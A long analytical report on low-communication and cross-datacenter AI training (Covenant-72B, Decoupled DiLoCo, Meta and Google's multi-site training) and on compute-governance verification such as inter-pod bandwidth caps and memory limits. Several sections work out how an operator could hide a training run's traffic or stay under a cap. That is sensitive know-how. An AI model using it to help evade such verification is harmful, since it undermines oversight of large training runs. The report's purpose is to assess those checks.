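As of early December 2026, Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest publicly known model trained from scratch over the internet, measured by total computation. Two later projects split the model itself between participants, so no participant needs a machine that can hold a full replica.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. The machines compressed their intermediate results about a hundredfold and passed them along a chain of seven stages. They got 63 percent as much training out of their chips as a conventional H100 cluster would have. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, a nineteenth of Covenant's total.

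Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind. It used 48 single A100 chips in five US data centers and reached about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. But the team stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so it used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant and did not produce a usable model.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute with the network's co-founder, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reported. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan by others to train a trillion-parameter model on the part of the network Covenant AI had used. No finished model of that size seems to have followed.

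### The gap to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models used a thousand times as much compute as internet-based runs, and that frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If that pace has held, the largest runs of late 2026 use between 2 and 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 5,000 times Covenant's total. Even open projects outside the biggest companies have used more compute than Covenant. Marin 535B-A23B, described in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), finished its main training in November 2026 without using the internet to connect its chips. It applies 23 billion parameters to each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant.

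Epoch AI found that internet-based training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than the frontier. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The large runs since then show slower growth. Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B almost 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished, and the model took eight times as much computation to train. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier, and no larger internet-based run has appeared in the nine months since. For now the gap is not closing, but a handful of runs is too few to establish a new trend, and a single well-funded project could change that.

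The gap in speed is probably also wider than Epoch AI calculated. It estimated that Covenant's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 300 times slower than a leading data center. The number of tokens that 20 participants processed per round implies a speed of about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data center.

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. It argues that developers can combine the known ways to reduce traffic with a tolerable loss of quality. It estimates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same performance, but this extrapolates far beyond DiLoCo's results, which cover up to eight replicas. Newer inner optimizers may reduce the penalty.

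The harder problem is gathering enough chips. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data center held less than 2 percent of them, so in principle there is plenty of capacity elsewhere. To estimate how much of it a network could attract, Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times Covenant's total and similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin miners, who get paid, have built equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

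Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for three to six more years of rapid growth, but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The range is wide because it depends on whether participants are more like volunteers or paid miners. The forecast concerns networks that have to recruit their participants. A government or company that already owned chips at many sites would not need to recruit, and the Covenant run suggests that the links between the sites would not prevent it from training across them.

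## Decoupled DiLoCo: training across data centers without a common clock

Google already owns chips at many sites, and in April 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a version of DiLoCo suited to such an owner. In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all sites follow one schedule of steps, so a slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each site train at its own speed and miss exchanges without stopping the others. The researchers wanted protection against hardware failures, not secrecy, but an observer can use the common schedule to recognize a run, so relaxing it also affects detection.

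### How the method works

Each replica trains on its own group of chips. A central program, the synchronizer, keeps the shared version of the model. It runs on ordinary processors, because it only has to store and average weights. The software cuts the model into 24 fragments that take turns, as in Streaming DiLoCo. In the experiments, one fragment was due at every step, so each fragment synchronized every 24 steps (H = 24). An exchange goes as follows:

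1. Each replica trains on its own data. After every step, it sends the synchronizer a short status message with its step count and the number of tokens it has processed since the last update to each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until at least K replicas have reported. This is the minimum quorum, and in most of the experiments K was 1.
3. The synchronizer waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that more replicas can report.
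4. It fetches the fragment from every replica that has reported and leaves out the others.
5. It compares each copy with its own old version, takes a weighted average of the differences and applies the outer optimizer.
6. It sends the new fragment to all replicas. Each replica overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives.

The replicas keep training throughout. An exchange may take two steps, so two fragments are usually in transit at once. The length of the grace window depends on how much of that time is left over:

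slack = 2 × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize).

In the running example, two steps take 20 seconds. If the first replica reports after three seconds and the exchange takes five, 12 seconds of slack remain, and the synchronizer can use part of that time to wait for other replicas. It keeps measuring these times and adjusts the window as the network speeds up or slows down.

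Replicas that run at different speeds will have processed different amounts of text, so the synchronizer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps).

Suppose a replica has taken 24 steps of 4 million tokens each. Its weight is 96 × 4 = 384, counting tokens in millions. A replica at half speed has taken 12 such steps and gets 48 × 4 = 192. A third replica has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps of 2 million tokens, so it gets 48 × 2 = 96. The second and third replicas have processed the same amount of text, but the formula gives tokens more weight when they come in fewer, larger steps.

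A plain average of outer gradients gets shorter as more replicas contribute, so Douillard, Rush and colleagues average the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update about the same length regardless of how many replicas contribute. With 16 replicas, doing this for everything except the model's token table raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 percent and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6 percent.

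### Why the synchronizer still waits

One experiment tested how much asynchrony the method can tolerate by training eight replicas of a two-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest replicas were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of artificial variation in speed.

| Rule for the synchronizer | Useful chip time | Text tests | Image tests |
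|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for one replica | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one, then a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually merged one replica at a time, and the model became much worse, especially at understanding images. The window restored the quality without leaving any replica idle. Good results therefore depended on most replicas contributing at about the same time. Although the replicas have no common clock, the synchronizer keeps its own count of steps and keeps the replicas roughly in time with each other.

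### What Google simulated

In the company's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, presented three comparisons with data parallelism. Two of them came from simulations.

In a simulation of training a five-billion-parameter model across eight data centers with one-second steps, data parallelism needed 198 Gbps links to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo, sending four bits per value, needed 0.84 Gbps. With five-second steps, the requirements fell to 40 Gbps for data parallelism and 0.17 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo.

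The published 0.84 Gbps looks too low for the schedule in the experiments. Sending one of 24 fragments every second takes about 1.4 Gbps by the ring formula, even at four bits per value. The published figures fit a schedule in which each fragment synchronizes about once every 100 steps, as in Streaming DiLoCo. With H = 24, the bandwidth reduction would be roughly 140-fold instead of 236-fold.

The second comparison concerns hardware failures. In the simulation, each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time spent on useful training. "Elastic" data parallelism can drop a broken group of chips and continue with the rest, but the whole run stops for tens of seconds while it does so.

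| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled, 8 replicas | Decoupled, 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Decoupled DiLoCo's 88 percent is more fairly compared with the 58 percent of the elastic version, which Google already uses, than with the 27 percent in the announcement. Decoupled DiLoCo does better because it divides the 1.2 million chips into eight replicas of 150,000. Each replica has a failure only every three and a half minutes, and the other seven keep training while it recovers. Eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total therefore do as well as one elastic run with 150,000.

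The assumed failure rate is deliberately high. If each chip failed once every eight years on average, 1.2 million chips would interrupt a run only as often as 150,000 do in the table. Elastic data parallelism would then keep at least about 88 percent of its chip time, and the case for decoupling would be weaker.

### What Google trained

The third comparison comes from real training. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, and conventionally trained ones averaged 64.4 percent. These averages seem to come from a five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens and evaluated on seven text tests and seven image tests. The researchers used on the order of a thousand chips and simulated failures by generating a list of them for a much larger hypothetical cluster, then reducing the batch according to that list.

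Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data parallelism at every size they tested. The text scores support this. At nine billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons, it scored 68.0 percent against 67.8 for data parallelism. On image tests it was slightly behind, at 55.3 against 56.2 percent, and it was two points behind at five billion parameters with a smaller training budget. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. After identical fine-tuning, the decoupled five-billion-parameter model did worse on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4 percent) and much better on math (35.4 against 23.8), which suggests that individual scores are noisy. In a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues, a different variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism, so good results also depend on careful engineering.

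The experiments also showed a limit to compression. The loss rose by 0.09 percent with four bits per value, but by 32 percent with two. Sarfi and colleagues had compressed values to two bits successfully, but they used error feedback.

The test most relevant to an observer used eight replicas of a 12-billion-parameter model spread across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. The run was about as fast as one with all replicas in the same data center, because each exchange fit within a single training step. Douillard reports that it was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization on the same connections. Conventional synchronization is slow on them because a full 16-bit gradient exchange for this model requires each site to send 42 GB, which takes 67 to 168 seconds at those speeds. But nobody would plan a conventional run on such a network, and the paper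 calls the comparison somewhat contrived. More importantly, the run needed no special lines. Douillard describes 2 to 5 Gbps as achievable with existing internet connections between data centers.

The method also lets an operator add spare chips for part of a run. The researchers started with four replicas and intermittently raised the number to as many as 16, to imitate chips that are free at night. This cut training time by 38 percent for the same total computation. The same extra chips cut data parallelism's training time by only 20 percent, and smaller additions made it slower, because it had to stop and send the model to each new replica.

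### What remains of the timing signature

Decoupled DiLoCo removes the most obvious pattern of plain DiLoCo, the long silence followed by a burst at every site. In the running example, one fragment holds about 2.9 billion values, and a new fragment is due every ten seconds. The amount of data that crosses the link depends on where the synchronizer runs. Google's version splits the synchronizer into as many parts as there are replicas, and these parts average their results by all-reduce. The bandwidth simulation assumes a ring between data centers, which is consistent with one part at each site. An operator could also run the whole synchronizer at one site.

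| Location of the synchronizer | Each site sends per step | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| One part at each site, 4-bit values | 2.55 GB | 2.0 Gbps |
| One part at each site, 16-bit values | 10.2 GB | 8.2 Gbps |
| All in one place, 16-bit values | 5.8 GB | 4.7 Gbps |

All three rates exceed Streaming DiLoCo's 0.49 Gbps because the fragments synchronize about four times as often. The last row uses 16 bits because a replica sends its fragment to the synchronizer uncompressed. The system compresses values only when the synchronizer's parts exchange them.

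Decoupled DiLoCo also avoids most shared pauses. When a machine joined INTELLECT-1, every other site stopped until the new machine had downloaded the model. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the others keep training while a returning replica copies the weights and the optimizer's statistics from one healthy replica. In the running example, that is 840 GB in one direction. The system allows 24 steps, or four minutes, for the transfer, which would require 28 Gbps, far more than the training itself uses. On a 5 Gbps line, the copy would take 22 minutes, and the other sites would have to wait once the four minutes had passed.

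Other regularities follow from the synchronizer's step count. The synchronizer works on one fragment at a time, fetches it from all the replicas that have reported, and sends the result to all of them at once. If it runs in one place, an observer of several sites would see their downloads start almost together, and most of their uploads within about a step of one another. If it has a part at each site, the parts must perform every all-reduce together, including the part belonging to a broken replica, which contributes zero. The traffic between sites could then be as regular as in Streaming DiLoCo, even though the chips at each site run at their own speed.

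The fragment sizes also repeat. The software makes the fragments as equal as it can, but the token table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, gets its own, much larger fragment. In the running example, an unusually large transfer would therefore occur every 24 steps, or every four minutes. On a line that is only just fast enough, the transfers would run together into a steady flow. On a 10 Gbps line, a typical 2.55 GB exchange would take two seconds out of every ten and be easy to separate from the next.

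A synchronizer in one place is also a hub that every site contacts. In the running example, it would receive and send about 37 Gbps, eight times as much as any one site. It runs on ordinary processors, so its location might have no AI chips, and an observer who watches only AI data centers could miss it. Placing one part of the synchronizer at each site removes the hub.

These are deductions from the design. Douillard, Rush and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could recognize a run. Their system does log every exchange, because small differences in timing determine which replicas contribute to an update, and a run could not be repeated exactly without that record. A verifier allowed to see the log would not have to guess from the traffic.

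### The opposite approach: very fast fiber

Many operators have bought faster links instead of sending less data. They connect several data centers with high-capacity fiber and train synchronously, as though all the chips were in one place. The industry calls this "scale-across". According to the research notes *multicluster training*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the term at a company conference in 2025.

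The main reason to train across data centers is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines whether developers can spread a run over several sites when no single site can get enough power. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each site gets a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity. Each site's gradient is the same size regardless of its share, so a site with a tenth of the chips needs about as much bandwidth as the largest one. This makes small sites unattractive for synchronous training, but also conspicuous if an operator uses them.

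NVIDIA tested the approach by training Nemotron-4 340B first on 3,072 chips in one data center, then on about 1,500 chips in each of two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. The two-site run reached over 96 percent of the single-site speed. Light covers that distance in only about five milliseconds, and the software overlapped communication between the sites with communication inside them. However, a 16-bit gradient for the model's 340 billion parameters is 680 GB, so with 30-second steps each site would have to send about 180 Gbps on average.

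Companies now sell such connections as a product. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart so customers can use them as one cluster. The service runs over 12 strands of dark fiber, which is cable already in the ground that a fiber customer lights with its own equipment. NVIDIA advertises 1.9 times faster communication between data centers with its Spectrum-XGS networking equipment, though this is the company's own figure.

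### Which approach do frontier developers use?

The most detailed public account comes from Meta. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but has run jobs on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings since Llama 4. These jobs are synchronous. Data parallelism spans the buildings, pipeline parallelism connects zones within a building, and tensor and expert parallelism stay inside a zone. The links between buildings can carry between an eighth and a third of what the chips could send if they all transmitted at once. Only 11.3 percent of total traffic travels between buildings.

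Meta now wants to use millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. To prepare, its engineers built a test network with up to 500 kilometers of fiber wound on spools. They considered only "lossless" ways to reduce the traffic, meaning methods that do not change the result of training, which rules out DiLoCo and its relatives. They wanted to spare the teams that tune and debug the models from having to work out whether the model or the communication method was at fault when a training run goes wrong.

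The traffic from synchronous training depends on how the work is divided between buildings. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, data parallelism between buildings was up to 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism on Meta's slowest test links. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster, because adding experts enlarges the gradients that data parallelism sends but not the intermediate results that pipeline parallelism sends. In one simulated workload, pipeline parallelism produced hundreds of exchanges between buildings in a single step, so an observer of the link would see a stream of small transfers between neighboring parts of the model instead of one large exchange.

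The evidence on Google supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings with data parallelism. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, earlier described high-bandwidth fiber upgrades at Google's campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles apart, and at another in Lincoln, about 50 miles away. It expected the campuses to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Google describes Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches under study, and neither the paper nor the announcement reports using it for a flagship Gemini model.

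The public record covers only two frontier developers in any detail, but it suggests that such developers prefer to train synchronously, with fast fiber between their sites, at least up to 2026 and where the sites are fairly close together. This preference makes sense while they can get the fiber. A line between two campuses costs little compared with hundreds of thousands of chips, and synchronous training avoids even a small risk to the model's quality.

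That could change for reasons unrelated to bandwidth. If failures become as disruptive at a million chips as Google's simulation suggests, a developer might decouple its replicas even within one campus to keep the chips busy. Decoupling would also let it combine old and new chips, or use spare capacity in distant regions. The familiar traffic signature would then fade even at companies that aren't hiding anything, so a verifier could no longer treat its absence as a sign of concealment.

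### What an observer would have to watch

Synchronous training over fiber produces the same strong traffic signature as ordinary training, but on private lines that a verifier would have to find and tap. Leases, building permits and optical equipment can reveal a high-capacity line but not its purpose, because cloud companies also connect their data centers to copy stored data. A verifier also has to decide what counts as one site. Someone who inspects each of Meta's buildings separately would find several medium-sized clusters and could miss that they are training one model.

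With Decoupled DiLoCo, the operator may not need a new line. Traffic of a few gigabits per second between two data centers is ordinary, and a single link may show only a steady flow in both directions. The best remaining evidence is the pattern that the synchronizer imposes on all the sites. An observer needs records from several sites to see it, timed by clocks that agree to within a few seconds.

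## Bandwidth caps inside declared data centers

An agreement can require the operator of a declared data center to rebuild its network so that large-scale training becomes very slow. A verifier then does not have to recognize a training run from its traffic. The operator would divide the chips into small groups, called pods. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links to each other, while a bandwidth cap would restrict the links between pods to roughly what inference needs. Smoothing the traffic into a steady flow, as Streaming DiLoCo does, would not evade the cap, because the cap limits volume. But the cap also turns one data center into many small sites with slow connections, and low-communication training can cope with those conditions.

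### From the Fixed Set to a calculated cap

Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND introduced the idea in 2024 as the "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but that an operator cannot easily connect to other chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents a similar restriction as a more targeted alternative to limiting who can have AI chips at all, though it might hamper other kinds of computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version with no fixed groups, in which a regulator can adjust a cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

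Most such proposals have had little engineering behind them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still described the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on as largely unexamined from an engineering perspective. Scher and Thiergart are an exception, because they calculated what the cap should be. Their version also works with existing chips, because the limit is set in the network equipment rather than the chip. The operator installs equipment with a physical switch that has two settings, about 1 megabit per second (Mbps) and the usual 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors can check the setting in person or through security cameras without seeing any code, data or model weights.

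Scher and Thiergart start from the bandwidth figures given earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, which are 131 GB per second for training on pods of 128 H100s and 85 KB per second for serving. They then assume that an operator cuts training traffic by a factor of 100 by exchanging updates every 100 steps, and by another factor of 100 by compressing them. Each pod then sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second, which is only about 150 times as much as inference needs. They set the cap at 125 KB per second (1 Mbps), which is somewhat more than inference needs and slows this compressed training run about 100-fold.

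The factor of 10,000 was a guess, partly based on a compression method that Wang and colleagues had tested only for fine-tuning. It looks cautious so far, because Covenant-72B later cut the data each participant sent by a factor of only about 2,200.

An operator could also use pipeline parallelism between pods instead of exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods training one huge model this way, with the model designed to keep its intermediate results small, at 5,000 values per token. At 16 bits per value, a 125 KB per second link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression increased that rate 100 times, the run would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's training.

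With a cap this low, loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest switching briefly to the fast setting, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in about 16 seconds. An operator could misuse that window to synchronize replicas, but it would help little. At Llama's pace, the replicas would train separately for about 28,000 steps between windows, which is far too long for DiLoCo.

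Wireless connections also have to be blocked. An ordinary 5G phone can transfer around 500 Mbps, several hundred times the cap, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They still rate the whole scheme as highly feasible within two years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper on how to build an international "pause button" for AI, accepts that fixed sets may bring modest benefits in the near term but argues that progress in distributed training undermines their premise. Scher and Thiergart agree that the cap may have to change as methods improve, but they doubt that training will ever need as little bandwidth as inference. The calculated cap is only about 50 percent above what inference needs, so a regulator could lower it much further only if operators compressed the text they send, which Scher and Thiergart think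 could reduce a token from 17 bits to less than one.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version of the mechanism and tested it on real chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They rented two machines on Microsoft Azure, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and connected the machines with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each machine represented a pod.

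A small program on each machine read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database. The software raised an alert if traffic between the machines stayed above 1 MB per second or exceeded 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a protocol in which the verifier suggests a limit and supplies the software, the operator installs the software, and the verifier checks the readings. An operator whose inference needs unusually high bandwidth can negotiate a different limit.

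They ran three kinds of work:

| Work | Model | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion parameters | 1–3 GB per second on average |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB per second |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of about 700 KB per second |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps |
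| DiLoCo, H = 500 | Llama 3.1 8B | None for long periods, then 150–200 MB per second |

Text inference used roughly 100,000 times less bandwidth than training. Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might force many pods to handle text only, but in the prototype, images and video each stayed under 1 MB per second. Video produced less traffic than images because the chips needed so long to compute each clip.

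DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still far exceeded the threshold and set off the alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore write in their abstract that the mechanism withstands DiLoCo. That is true of the alert, but they describe no run under an enforced cap. They conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would keep prohibited runs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is clearly right for ordinary training, because 10 TB would take almost four months to transfer instead of about an hour and a half. But the 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take 28 hours, a delay that would hardly prevent the run.

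The DiLoCo test was also easy. An outer gradient for eight billion parameters is 16 GB at 16 bits per value and 32 GB at 32 bits, so 100 GB is about three to six full exchanges. The updates arrived in large bursts and were neither split into fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, nor heavily compressed, as in SparseLoCo.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor's biggest weakness is that it runs on the operator's own machines, where an average developer could make it report false numbers. It also covers only the main network card and the connections inside each machine. Its readings are 15 seconds apart and can miss short bursts, though the hourly total would still count them. The prototype can therefore help a cooperative company show what it is doing, but it is not yet a check on a hostile government. A separate device that enforces the cap would be harder to fool. According to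 Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo has prototyped one that limits traffic with network processors attached to each tray of chips.

The other weakness is that the tests used four older chips and small models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the thresholds apply only to their setup. A cap of 1 MB per second would probably be too low for a modern pod, since they estimate that 72 chips serving the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 need about 1.4 MB per second for text. Image generation came close to that cap on their small cluster with one request every two seconds, so a pod with dozens of faster chips would far exceed it. The image result supports the claim that inference needs much less bandwidth than training, but it doesn't show that one low cap would suit every kind of inference.

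The prototype is good evidence that the mechanism is cheap and simple. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install basic monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks without buying equipment. The traffic can stay encrypted, because the verifier only needs to know its volume.

### What a cap does to the running example

Available estimates of the right cap differ by a factor of 1,000. The high estimate comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology. The brief estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs up to 6 MB per second for reading text and 30 to 60 MB per second for requests with many images. To leave some room above that, Lucid Computing recommends a cap of 1 Gbps, or 125 MB per second.

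Suppose each of the eight sites in the running example is a pod, and the operator uses DiLoCo with H = 100 and 4-bit values. In each exchange, every pod sends 2 × 7/8 × 35 = 61 GB and receives the same amount. The 100 steps between exchanges take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The table compares this with SparseLoCo at Covenant-72B's settings, where each pod receives 13.4 GB every 300 seconds. It assumes that the chips keep training during an exchange and wait only if they finish their next set of steps before the exchange ends.

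| Cap per pod | Source of the figure | One DiLoCo exchange | Slowdown with DiLoCo | Slowdown with SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 MB per second (1 Mbps) | Scher and Thiergart | 5.7 days | 490-fold | 360-fold |
| 1 MB per second | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 17 hours | 61-fold | 45-fold |
| 6 MB per second | Lucid Computing's estimate for text | 2.8 hours | 10-fold | 7-fold |
| 125 MB per second (1 Gbps) | Lucid Computing's recommended cap | 8 minutes | None | None |

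The 1 Gbps cap does not slow this run. Each of Streaming DiLoCo's 25 fragments would take about 20 seconds to transfer, or two training steps, which is well within the five-step maximum delay that Douillard and colleagues recommend. At 1 MB per second, by contrast, the pods would compute for 17 minutes and then wait for most of a day.

An operator could respond to a low cap by synchronizing less often. With H = 500, the slowdown at 1 MB per second falls from 61-fold to 12-fold, but the model is worse. In OpenDiLoCo's larger test, the loss was 2.4 percent higher at that interval. The delay a cap causes therefore depends on how much model quality the operator is willing to lose, and a verifier has to consider both.

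A cap that makes cheating pointless in a small data center could still leave it worthwhile in a very large one. With eight pods and a 61-fold slowdown, the operator would train faster on a single pod. But adding pods to a ring hardly changes how much data each one has to send, while every pod adds computing power. Under the same cap, a thousand pods would slow down about 70-fold and train as fast as 14 pods without a cap. With a cap of 6 MB per second, they would match about 85. However, researchers have not shown that DiLoCo works well with a thousand replicas.

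### Training that hardly uses the links

A bandwidth cap between pods cannot prevent training inside a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. In about 110 days, it could do as much computation as the Covenant-72B run without sending anything to another pod. That amount of computation is tiny by the standards of the largest models, but newer chips can do more in the same time. One rack of 72 recent chips would need only about 19 days to match the Covenant-72B run, based on Lucid Computing's estimate of the rack's speed.

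Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list it among the downsides and leave the analysis to later work, but INTELLECT-2's figures allow a rough estimate. At 1 MB per second, a sampler would need 17 hours to download the full 62 GB of weights. If the trainer had sent only the changes, about 0.6 GB, the download would have taken ten minutes. The samplers needed longer than that to generate a batch of answers, so the cap would not have delayed them. At Scher and Thiergart's lower cap, the same download would take 80 minutes, and the samplers would have to work with somewhat older weights, which reinforcement learning often tolerates.

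The cap is more effective for bigger models. In Fireworks AI's figures, each update to a trillion-parameter model contained 22 GB of changes, which would take six hours to send at 1 MB per second. But an operator who trains only an adapter of a few megabytes could send it in seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name adapters as another method that might defeat the mechanism.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that limits on the links between pods may not slow developers down much if they come to spend most of their training computation on generating data by inference. The cap was designed for pre-training, in which every replica has to share its updates to every parameter. It is much weaker evidence that no one is improving an existing model than that no one is pre-training a new one.

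### Adding a limit on memory

Lucid Computing's August 2026 design combines a loose bandwidth cap with a second obstacle to training, limited memory in each pod. DiLoCo requires each site to hold a whole replica of the model, and training takes several times as much memory per parameter as inference. A pod with just enough memory to serve today's largest model therefore can't hold a replica of a much larger one during training.

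The example pod is one rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The chips have 13.5 TB of fast memory, and the slower memory of the rack's ordinary processors brings the total to 30.5 TB. Lucid Computing assumes that a current frontier model has six trillion parameters, its estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At eight bits per parameter, that model takes up 6 TB and fits easily in one pod. Training a model ten times as large would need at least 480 TB, or 960 TB with the usual number formats. A single replica would occupy 36 to 71 pods if it used only the chips' own memory.

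The pods that share a replica would then have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Lucid Computing works out the cost as follows, giving the operator the benefit of the doubt:

1. The operator uses all 30.5 TB, so a replica needs only 16 pods, each with a successive part of the model.
2. Every token crosses the 15 boundaries between these parts twice, once forward and once back, with 32 KB each time. That comes to about 1 MB per token.
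3. At 125 MB per second, the cap allows about 127 tokens per second for each pod in the run. Without a cap, each pod would contribute 12,000. The slowdown is 94-fold.
4. A router that the verifier has approved sends each incoming request to a random pod. Only one pod in 16 holds the part of the model that needs a given result, so the operator has to send it about 16 times on average. The slowdown rises to about 1,500-fold.
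5. If the operator can compress the intermediate results fourfold without harming the model, the slowdown falls to about 370-fold.

Lucid Computing rounds this down to a conservative minimum of 350-fold. It estimates that at a 370-fold slowdown, an operator with 10,000 pods (720,000 chips) would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, using chip time worth $50 billion to $100 billion. Without the restrictions, 440 pods could finish the same run in three months.

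These numbers rely on the random router, and its effect depends on who assigns pods to routers. If the operator could group the pods to suit the training run, the router's random choice would no longer matter, and the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold with compression. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that auditors control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly. Moving each pod's part of the model to match a new assignment would take 30 to 70 hours through the capped links. Extra storage would also weaken the restriction, so inspectors would have to check what is in each rack.

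Under this design, operators would have to do more than cap bandwidth. Each pod could only accept prompts and return answers. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, it would have to send a request to software outside the pod, which would return the result as a new prompt, possibly to a different pod. Lucid Computing expects this to be a modest change for ordinary text services but disruptive for research that involves fine-tuning or frequent code changes.

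The estimates warrant caution. Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in verification technology, and when it published the brief it had neither built the system nor let anyone try to break it. Anthropic's Claude generated the appendix containing the calculations. The main result follows from the stated formula, but the appendix also gives about 10 billion parameters as the size of the largest public DiLoCo-type runs, although Covenant-72B was seven times as large. The brief's headline figure also varies, from at least 350-fold in the main text to 100-fold in the appendix's summary.

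A more basic limitation is that the protection depends on how much larger the new model is. If it is twice the size of the current one instead of ten times, with layers of the same width, the formula gives a slowdown of about 300-fold, or 75-fold with compression. The memory limit has no effect on models below a certain size. Even without the ordinary processors' memory, the example pod could hold the data structures needed to train a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters, at the eight bytes per parameter that Lucid Computing assumes.

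Lucid Computing acknowledges that models small enough for one pod are outside the design's scope, but adds that the cap and the router still prevent an operator from training them efficiently across many pods. That second claim is wrong for the running example. At the assumed speed, a pod would process a batch of four million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model in about six seconds, so 100 steps would take about 580 seconds. An exchange among eight pods takes 490 seconds at 1 Gbps, which fits within that time. The random router would do little to prevent this, because every pod needs the same average.

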